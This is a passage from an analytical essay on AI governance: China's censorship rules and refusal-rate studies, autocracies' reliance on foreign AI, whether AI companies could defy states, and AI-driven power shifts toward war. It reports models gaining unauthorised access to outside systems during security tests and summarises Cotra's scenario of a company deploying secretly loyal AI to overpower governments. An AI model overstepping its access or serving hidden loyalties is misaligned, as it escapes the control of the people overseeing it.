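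Chen's second risk is that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, and he cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this. The third is espionage, including leaks by Chinese users who enter sensitive material into foreign AI products. The fourth is that countries with a lead in AI will use export controls and closed technology to hold others back, an obvious reference to the United States. The fifth is that AI is developing faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The sixth is that AI is changing warfare. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thinks AI went from a supporting role to a key one.

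Some newspapers overstated the essay's warning. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reported that Chen had warned AI "could bring an end to Communist party rule" and called the risk "immediate". Chen's published list of risks contains no such forecast, and the Chinese word he used means the threat is direct, not imminent. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) was closer to the text, describing a possible direct threat to the Party's control. In Party usage, "political security" centres on the Party's leadership and the socialist system, so Chen was writing about the regime's security. But he described the danger as something enemies might do with AI, and did not present collapse as likely.

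None of his six headings mentions unemployment or AI escaping human control. Chinese leaders have raised loss of control elsewhere. In July 2026 Xi asked an international conference in Shanghai how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, according to People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026). But a security minister's job is to find hostile forces, and his ministry gains influence if the Party accepts that those forces are the main problem. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says Chen views AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry.

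Chen's first remedy is the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data. He also wants a platform for monitoring AI risks, faster legislation and more research on chips and software. He does not propose slowing AI down. That same week China's foreign ministry complained about "threat narratives" when reporters asked about American warnings, and the Party-run Global Times called the idea of containing China's AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) sets China's warnings about AI beside its refusal to slow down. The two are consistent if Beijing believes that falling behind the United States would also endanger the Party.

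### How a chatbot gets permission to speak

China controls what chatbots tell the public mostly by making companies responsible for it. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this process in 2024. The rules do not apply to laboratories or companies that use a model only internally.

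*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a technical standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets out what the assessment should involve. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on 1 November, and covers 31 categories of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. They also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what the model produces.

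The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. That document also required developers to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. To pass a test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second.

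The limit on needless refusals shows that regulators know censorship has drawbacks. A company that feared only punishment would train its chatbot to avoid politics altogether, which would annoy customers and make the chatbot useless for teaching the Party's version of history. The limit pushes companies to produce approved answers wherever they exist.

It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply these numbers. The 2025 standard is officially a recommendation, although a company that needs the CAC's approval has a strong reason to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the introduction to an English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But there is evidence that the authorities enforce controls on political content. Pan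 and Xu cite the CAC's own account of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive material.

### Companions and agents

Two newer kinds of product do not fit this system well. One is the AI companion, a chatbot with a human-like personality that people may talk to for hours. China's rules on human-like services took effect in July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. It would also have required a security assessment for any service with a million registered users, and it repeated the usual ban on content that endangers national security.

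Much of the draft was about addiction, mental health and children, and a democracy could adopt many of the same provisions. One can also infer a political reason for them. Censors can delete a public post before it spreads, but a conversation with an AI companion is private and different every time. The experiments on persuasion suggest that such a conversation can change opinions, at least for a while, and a lonely user may trust a companion far more than a participant in an experiment trusts an unfamiliar chatbot.

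The other new product is the AI agent, which uses other software to carry out tasks such as booking a journey or editing a company's files. In May 2026 the government issued a policy that promotes agents and limits their use. Test questions that show what a chatbot is likely to answer are a poor guide to what an agent will do after twenty steps on somebody else's computer. The AI Plus targets make it hard for officials to hold agents back until they have a better test.

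### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is the most careful comparison of political censorship in Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations and recorded whether it refused, how long its answer was, and whether the answer was completely inaccurate.

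| Model, asked in Chinese | Year tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The results on accuracy were more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

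Learning from a censored internet seems to explain only part of why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, as one would expect if the training data mattered, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was much narrower on 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss within limits, so weaker technology or different customers cannot explain all of the gap on more sensitive topics.

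ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This timing suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM was developed at a university and may have differed for other reasons. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the study also provides little evidence of how censorship has changed since.

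In everyday use, refusals are much rarer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models across many social topics between July and September 2025, and found that DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals were concentrated on subjects that are sensitive in China. In English they were more common on free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Someone who uses DeepSeek for homework or spreadsheets may never notice that it is censored.

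### Whether censorship makes the models worse

General tests show little sign that political censorship also makes models worse at coding or science. If it did, Beijing would have to choose between control and growth. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the world's best open-weight model in December 2026 even though its developer works under Chinese rules, and Qian attributes the remaining gap with the leading American models to a shortage of chips and memory.

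One reason may be that much of the censorship happens late in the process, when the model already has the information to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the final answer or reworded. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer. Such a filter can hide a fact about a protest without affecting the model's ability to solve an equation.

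The harm is easier to find where politics overlaps with another subject. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, the model supported suppressing the parents who had protested and restricting press coverage, on the grounds that false information might cause panic. A health official who relied on that advice could miss a future poisoning. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no political terms, and 27% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Nobody has shown why, and CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had intended it.

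These effects are narrow, but they could matter more as AI Plus brings models into government offices. Officials who ask a censored model about unrest or a local scandal may get the Party line back, which would worsen the problem of rulers trusting their own governments' figures. A ministry could avoid this by running an uncensored model internally, since the 2023 rules cover only services for the public, but it would have to trust its staff with answers that the Party keeps from the public.

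To comply with the Chinese rules, companies employ staff to write test questions, throw away data and wait weeks for products to be approved. A large company can absorb this more easily than a start-up. The total burden is unknown because no developer has published results from training the same model with and without the rules.

### Does Beijing loosen when it feels behind?

A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes a rule for predicting Beijing's priorities: China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and reassert ideological control when they feel strong.

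The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020, the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Then, when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, the Party cracked down on China's big technology firms and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

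ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in AI, at a time of weak growth, American chip controls and protests against lockdowns. In April 2023 the CAC, China's internet regulator, published a first draft of its generative AI rules, which required all training data and output to be true and accurate. No developer could guarantee that. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was less strict. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood with a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

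The fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 restored the leaders' confidence while the economy remained weak. Carnegie's two explanatory factors pointed in opposite directions for the first time, which, according to the paper, made Beijing's next moves hard to predict.

Since then Beijing has promoted AI and tightened control over it at the same time. AI Plus began in August 2025, the duty to label synthetic content in September and the new security standard in November. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on supporting AI research and supervising risks more closely. The policy on agents and the rules on companions followed. This fits Carnegie's account, but almost anything else would have fit it too, because a confident government with a weak economy could be expected either to promote AI or to tighten control.

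Chen's essay fits the pattern less well. He describes a China held back by a foreign monopoly and in need of better chips, as an official who feels behind would, yet he asks for more control. It is also hard to tell when Beijing feels strong except from its policies, which makes the argument circular. Rules also take time to write. The standard that took effect in November 2025 developed from a document of early 2024, when, by Carnegie's account, Beijing was loosening control.

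A simpler explanation is that the CAC regulates each new product once enough people are using it. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms when they were already selecting news for hundreds of millions of people, then for deepfakes, chatbots and companions. On this view, the leaders' confidence affects how strict a rule is, but not whether there is one. The best evidence for Carnegie's explanation is that the 2023 draft was softened within three months, and the most obvious reason is the pressure to catch up. But this is a single case, and four periods are too few to establish a cycle.

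### Why Beijing allows open-weight models

Beijing encourages Chinese developers to release open-weight models, even though this weakens the Party's control over them. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers that release advanced models this way. On the day Chen's essay appeared, Xi proposed open-source AI as one of five initiatives for the BRICS group of countries, according to a headline carried with Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and a skilled user can train the censorship out. The American company Perplexity did so with DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release and published the result.

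China's official reason for releasing open-weight models is fairness to poorer countries, which Chen contrasts with the "closed-source ecosystems" of China's rivals. Influence is probably a stronger motive. Fedasiuk, in *China’s AI is spreading fast. Here’s how to stop the security risks*, reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times. His article argues for countermeasures, and downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer can download a model many times, but use is clearly growing. Open weights also suit a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware.

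Open-weight models pose less of a risk at home than they seem to. A company that builds a public chatbot on one still has to file it and pass the tests. Individuals can run an uncensored version on a private computer, but few have the equipment or skill to run a good one. Those who do can learn forbidden facts but cannot easily spread them, because Chinese social networks are censored too. The risk would grow if powerful models could run on an ordinary phone, or if an open-weight model became good enough at hacking to threaten the infrastructure Chen worries about.

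These reasons are inferences, since no Chinese leader has published an account of why the Party accepts the risk. Companies have their own motives, such as attracting engineers and winning customers who would not otherwise trust an unknown Chinese supplier.

### Autocracies that depend on others

China can build nearly everything it needs except the most advanced chips. Most other autocracies depend on foreign suppliers for both chips and models, so they have to consider the risks from those suppliers as well as from their own citizens.

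Russia has capable engineers and its own chatbots, including GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Vladimir Putin said in November 2023 that a foreign monopoly over such systems in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. There is some evidence that a model's origin matters. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. Models from Russia, China, Arabic-speaking countries and the West differed in whom they portrayed positively. The Chinese models also differed among themselves, depending on whether their developers targeted customers at home or abroad.

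Since 2022, sanctions have made it hard for Russia to buy advanced chips, which limits how far it can act on Putin's warning. Some Russian companies save computing power by starting from Chinese models. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's weights are open, so neither Alibaba nor Beijing can take back the version T-Bank used, but Russian developers still depend on China to release the next one.

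The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and want AI to provide an income when oil no longer does. They have accepted dependence on the United States for the technology. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company chaired by the crown prince, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

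Washington could therefore slow either country's AI programme by refusing the next licence. The rulers seem to accept this risk, probably because they already rely on American weapons and because American companies want their data centres. They have also kept some access to Chinese technology. K2 Think, a model that an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, was built on the Chinese model Qwen. The Gulf's rulers appear to worry less than China's leaders about what chatbots tell their citizens, but this may partly be because there is much less research on how they control AI content.

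Zimbabwe has far less to bargain with. In 2018 its government agreed to a national facial-recognition programme with CloudWalk, a company from Guangzhou. Press reports at the time said that CloudWalk would receive images of Zimbabweans, which would help it improve its software's poor accuracy on darker skin. The government was in effect offering these images in partial exchange for the system. It is unclear how much of the system Zimbabwe built.

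Zimbabwe's government cannot make a foreign developer register its chatbot or put it through a political test. Open-weight models are free to download, but running them for a whole country takes computers and reliable electricity, and Zimbabwe is short of both. The government can turn off the internet, as it did in January 2019 during protests over fuel prices. Most Zimbabweans were paying for things by mobile phone at the time, so the shutdown also left many of them unable to buy food.

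## Could an AI company become powerful enough to defy a state?

Companies often don't do what weak governments want. Zimbabwe's government, for example, cannot make an American AI company change its model, though it can turn off the internet. To defy a strong government, a company would have to refuse a lawful order that the government was determined to enforce, and stay in business.

A company might be able to defy a state if it had enough money, provided a service the state could not do without, had influence over the politicians who give the orders, or could resist the state by force. AI companies have a lot of money but almost no ability to use force.

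### Money

The leading AI developers now earn as much as some governments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, but notes that the two have counted revenue differently in the past. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The companies that own most of the data centres spend far more. *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026) puts the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, at $720 billion to $745 billion for 2026.

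Singh and Reuel (2025) point out in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that some technology firms are worth more than the yearly output of many small countries. But a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect it to make, and no government can spend its country's whole output. It is fairer to compare a company's income with a government's, and its investment with the cost of a large public programme. The government figures below come from national budgets and, for military spending, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

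| Income or spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion | third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's revenue | about $17 billion | third quarter of 2026 |
| Kenya's government budget | about $33 billion | 2025/26 |
| China's military spending (estimate) | about $314 billion | 2024 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–745 billion | 2026 (planned) |
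| United States military spending | about $1 trillion | 2024 |
| United States federal revenue | about $5.2 trillion | 2025 fiscal year |

In three months, Anthropic took in about half as much money as Kenya's government budgets for a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about 2% as much as the US government collects in an average quarter. The four larger companies' capital spending is more than twice China's estimated military budget.

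Revenue is a poor measure of power over a state, partly because the companies have already promised much of it to others. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) found $630 billion of computing contracts in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when its revenue reached $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Customers can also leave. Five of them supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and most of its customers pay only for what they use.

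Anthropic held $122 billion in cash before its November share sale, which together with a private placement raised over $107 billion more, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a government can freeze a company's bank accounts. It can also force people to pay taxes, whereas a company needs willing customers and courts that will make them pay their bills.

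Revenue can understate a company's power too. A company that kept its best model to itself would earn nothing from selling it, even if the model could break into any computer in the world.

### Services that governments need

The best-known argument that technology companies rival states is based on their control of services. The political scientist Ian Bremmer summarised it in 2021 in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* He thinks the largest companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they built it and set its rules, and a growing share of work, politics and private life takes place there. After President Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed him from their platforms. Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies acted without an order from any court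 or legislature.

This example shows that companies could silence a sitting president on their own services, but not that they could defy him for long. Trump won the presidency again in 2024, and in 2025 Meta, X and YouTube agreed to pay a total of almost $60 million to settle his lawsuits over the bans. The companies were subject to American courts throughout, unlike a sovereign, which normally answers to no higher authority. Bremmer himself concedes that their servers, money and staff are all in territory that states control.

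Bremmer's later example, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, is stronger. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Bremmer recounts that Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, so Musk could block the operation.

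Governments have found AI models easier to replace. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that about three months after falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The Pentagon had reason to exaggerate, and the remaining workflows may be the hardest to move. But if the claim is roughly right, the US military did not depend heavily on any one model in mid-2026.

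A government can switch AI suppliers more easily than it can replace what they know about their models, because it would still depend on the new supplier to learn what the new models can do. Segal notes that AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared.

### Influence over politics

An executive who can direct part of a government has less need to defy it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans win in 2024, and Trump then gave him wide authority over federal staff and data. Bremmer argues that some technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state now want to capture it, partly because AI and other new technologies cannot grow without its support.

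But Musk's influence depended on Trump's favour. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and within a week they were quarrelling in public. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to carry astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided it could not do without most of them. The state and the company needed each other too much to carry out their threats.

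Political spending aimed at AI policy has been smaller. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By comparison, the 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion in total.

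AI companies could afford to spend far more than $20 million, which Anthropic earned about every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. But money given to opposing sides partly cancels out, and spending cannot always overcome public hostility. The Korea Times suggests that AI arguably helped the Democrats, many of them sceptical of data centres, win a sweeping victory in the 2026 midterms. Lobbying may be more effective, because officials who write rules for a new technology often rely on the companies to explain it. The number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025.

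### Force, and Cotra's argument

Unlike AI companies, the British East India Company had an army. It also governed territory and collected taxes, as Singh and Reuel point out, but Parliament still transferred its Indian possessions to the Crown in 1858.

The closest thing AI companies have to force is their models' ability to break into computers. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, as the company disclosed in its prospectus. These were accidents, but a company could use the same skills deliberately.

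The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company could go from this position to threatening the US military. She starts by claiming that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Models can already find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to repair them in time. Cotra expects people to need AI defences against AI-driven fraud, propaganda and eventually armed drones as well.

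This assumes that a defender needs AI about as good as the attacker's, and that nothing simpler would work. That is reasonable for software flaws but weaker elsewhere, because a bank can ask a customer to come in person and an army can keep its most important weapons off any network.

A government can need AI without depending on a single company for it. Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. While that lasts, a government can play suppliers off against each other. The comparison depends on the public being able to see how good each company's AI is, so it would miss a much better model that a company kept secret.

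A company's lead in capability could widen if AI greatly sped up AI research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 19% better. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month instead, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times better.

This step depends on research speeding up that much, which a shortage of chips or slow experiments could prevent. It also assumes that rivals stay three months behind, although they might steal the leader's methods or hire its staff. Even if they do stay that far behind, they will reach the leader's current level in three months, so the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into something lasting, such as weapons or control of the government's computers, before then.

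AI companies are trying to speed up research in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that capabilities may then advance faster than safety work. The prospectus is good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but companies list many risks that never happen.

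If the lead did become very large, Cotra thinks police and soldiers would have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend them against that same AI. The company could sell them systems that were secretly loyal to it, or keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. This argument depends on the government failing to intervene while the lead is growing, and on the company's employees going along with the plan.

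Cotra doubts that governments can rely on keeping several companies evenly matched, because a close race leaves less time for safety. She would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they do both. The sales requirement would end companies' exclusive access to their models, but it could also let criminals get dangerous models sooner.

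### What a government can do to a company

One reader replied to Cotra that governments were much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by them. A government like that of the United States can pressure a company in many ways without nationalising it.

AI companies need chips, and a government can block their sale or export. They also need a lot of electricity. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the current amount. They note that a state could threaten to cut companies off from the grid. A company cannot hide a data centre or move it abroad quickly.

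The law protects nearly everything else a company has. Anthropic's $630 billion of computing contracts are useful to it only if courts enforce them. Its models are files that a thief could copy, so it relies on property law and, against foreign spies, on the government's help. Losing government contracts would also hurt a company, though less if it had thousands of business customers.

Police can also arrest the people in charge, as French police did in August 2024 when Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, landed near Paris. Nolan reports that a special share structure concentrates power over Anthropic in its seven co-founders. This helps them resist shareholders, but it also means a government would need to pressure only a few people.

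Anthropic has already given way to government pressure. In June 2026 it took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its AI safe and would not bend to political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The June episode suggests the company would find this promise hard to keep if the government gave it a direct order.

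Using these powers can do harm, however. Chris Wysopal, a security executive whom Roytburg quotes, objected that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies used them to find flaws in their own code. Officials must also be willing to act, which is less likely if a company's owner helped to elect them, and they must act in time. If Cotra is right about how quickly a lead could grow, a government that waited for proof of danger might find that its police and army already depended on the company.

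### Weaker states

Most governments have far less to threaten a company with. Their countries don't make advanced chips or host the main data centres, and the company's executives may never visit. These governments can still block a service, tax its local sales or arrest its local staff. Brazil blocked X for more than a month in 2024 until the company complied with court orders. But Brazil has over 200 million people, and a company might leave a smaller market rather than comply. Singh and Reuel argue that the threat of leaving could deter strict rules even in Singapore, where the technology industry supplied 17.7% of the economy's output in 2024.

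A weak government that confronts an American company may also have to confront the United States. In a 2025 essay reproduced in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*, Bremmer says foreign governments are increasingly reluctant to crack down on American technology firms because Washington might retaliate. Much of the company's power in such a case comes from the US government, and the company could lose it after a quarrel with the president.

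Weaker states can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers and using open-weight models, but many would have to rent computers from a foreign cloud provider to run those models.

### Companies that own the computers

Cloud providers can cut off both governments and other companies. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler in 2021, the social network went offline. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then, so the cutoff had a limited effect on a government that could find another provider.

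AI developers are more exposed. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Media reports cited by Roytburg say that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the White House what Amazon had found about a flaw in one of Anthropic's models, and that the June order followed.

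A developer that tried to defy a government would need its cloud providers to defy the government too. They would have little reason to take that risk for a competitor, but they would also be reluctant to drop a large customer. Google's cloud business had $460 billion of contracted future sales in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and customers might leave if they thought Google could cut them off without warning.

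Google builds frontier models, as Anthropic does, but it also designs its own chips and owns its data centres. If it became the leading company in Cotra's scenario, no cloud provider could stop it. But it owns far more buildings and equipment that the US government could seize.

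## Could AI upset the balance of power between states and lead to war?

The US government could seize Google's data centres, but it could not seize a Chinese company's data centres in China without starting a war. No court or police force stands above states, so a state that fears a rival's AI has to rely on its own strength or on the rival's promises. AI would make war more likely if it made those promises harder to believe.

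### Why a state might fight before it weakens

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders may hide how strong or determined they are, so the other side offers too little. States may also face a commitment problem. A state that will be much stronger in a few years can promise to be generous then, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Robert Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

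An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year. Each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the territory for ever is worth 10 units. One of the states is in decline. If it fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning the territory for good, and it loses 1 unit in the fighting either way. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to it on average.

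If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole territory, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival only has to offer what the declining state could expect from fighting then. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning has dropped by 6 percentage points, to 44%. War next year would be worth 4.4 − 1 = 3.4 units, or 3.06 in this year's terms, so peace is worth 1 + 3.06 = 4.06, slightly more than fighting now. If the chance drops by 7 points, peace is worth only 3.97, and the state attacks.

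In general, let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning now, Δ the drop in that chance by next year, δ the weight it gives to next year and *c* the cost of war. It fights if

p + δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 + c(1 − δ)

With *p* at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the drop that leads to war depends on the cost as follows.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Drop in its chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
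| 1 unit | more than 6.7 points |
| 2 units | more than 7.8 points |
| 3 units | more than 8.9 points |
| 4 units or more | no drop is large enough |

If fighting loses the state 4 units, war is worth only 1 unit to it. It can get that much by holding the territory this year, so peace is at least as good as war even if the state gets nothing afterwards.

Nuclear weapons matter so much to this argument because they raise the cost of war far above the value of almost any territory. A declining state therefore has little reason to attack when both it and its rival have them. But the example assumes that the worst peace, in which the state loses the territory but survives, is worth zero. A government that expected its rival to disarm and overthrow it would fear something much worse. Even if war cost 10 units, it would attack if it expected submission next year to cost it about 7.

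The historical record is mixed on whether shifts in the balance of power lead to war. Before 1914, German generals worried that Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to fight by about 1917, and some of them wanted war sooner. But American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union declined in the 1980s without fighting the United States, and its nuclear arsenal meant it did not have to fear an invasion.

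### Could AI shift power that quickly?

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues call it, predicts the largest shift in power. It holds that once AI can do most AI research, the leading country's advantage will keep growing, because better AI will also design better chips and relieve shortages of computing power and energy. The leader would then use this AI to develop weapons its rivals could not match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such a lead would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

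A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to act early. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that states could take military action to prevent such a feedback loop. Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid this with a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on its own AI. But this deal would face a commitment problem, because China would have no way to enforce the American promises after falling behind.

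The doctrine could be wrong for several reasons. Research may not speed up enough, which is also a weakness in Cotra's argument about companies, and new weapons still have to be built and tested, and people trained to use them. Nuclear deterrence is especially hard to defeat because an attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that transmit orders, or shoot down the missiles that remained. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubt that AI will make this possible, partly because the defending state can adapt. Stopping almost every warhead would not be enough. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If it could launch them all and an attacker stopped 99%, six would still get through.

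I would be surprised, on this evidence, if AI removed nuclear deterrence within a few years. 

But leaders act on what they expect, so a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might disperse its missiles, put them on higher alert or attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

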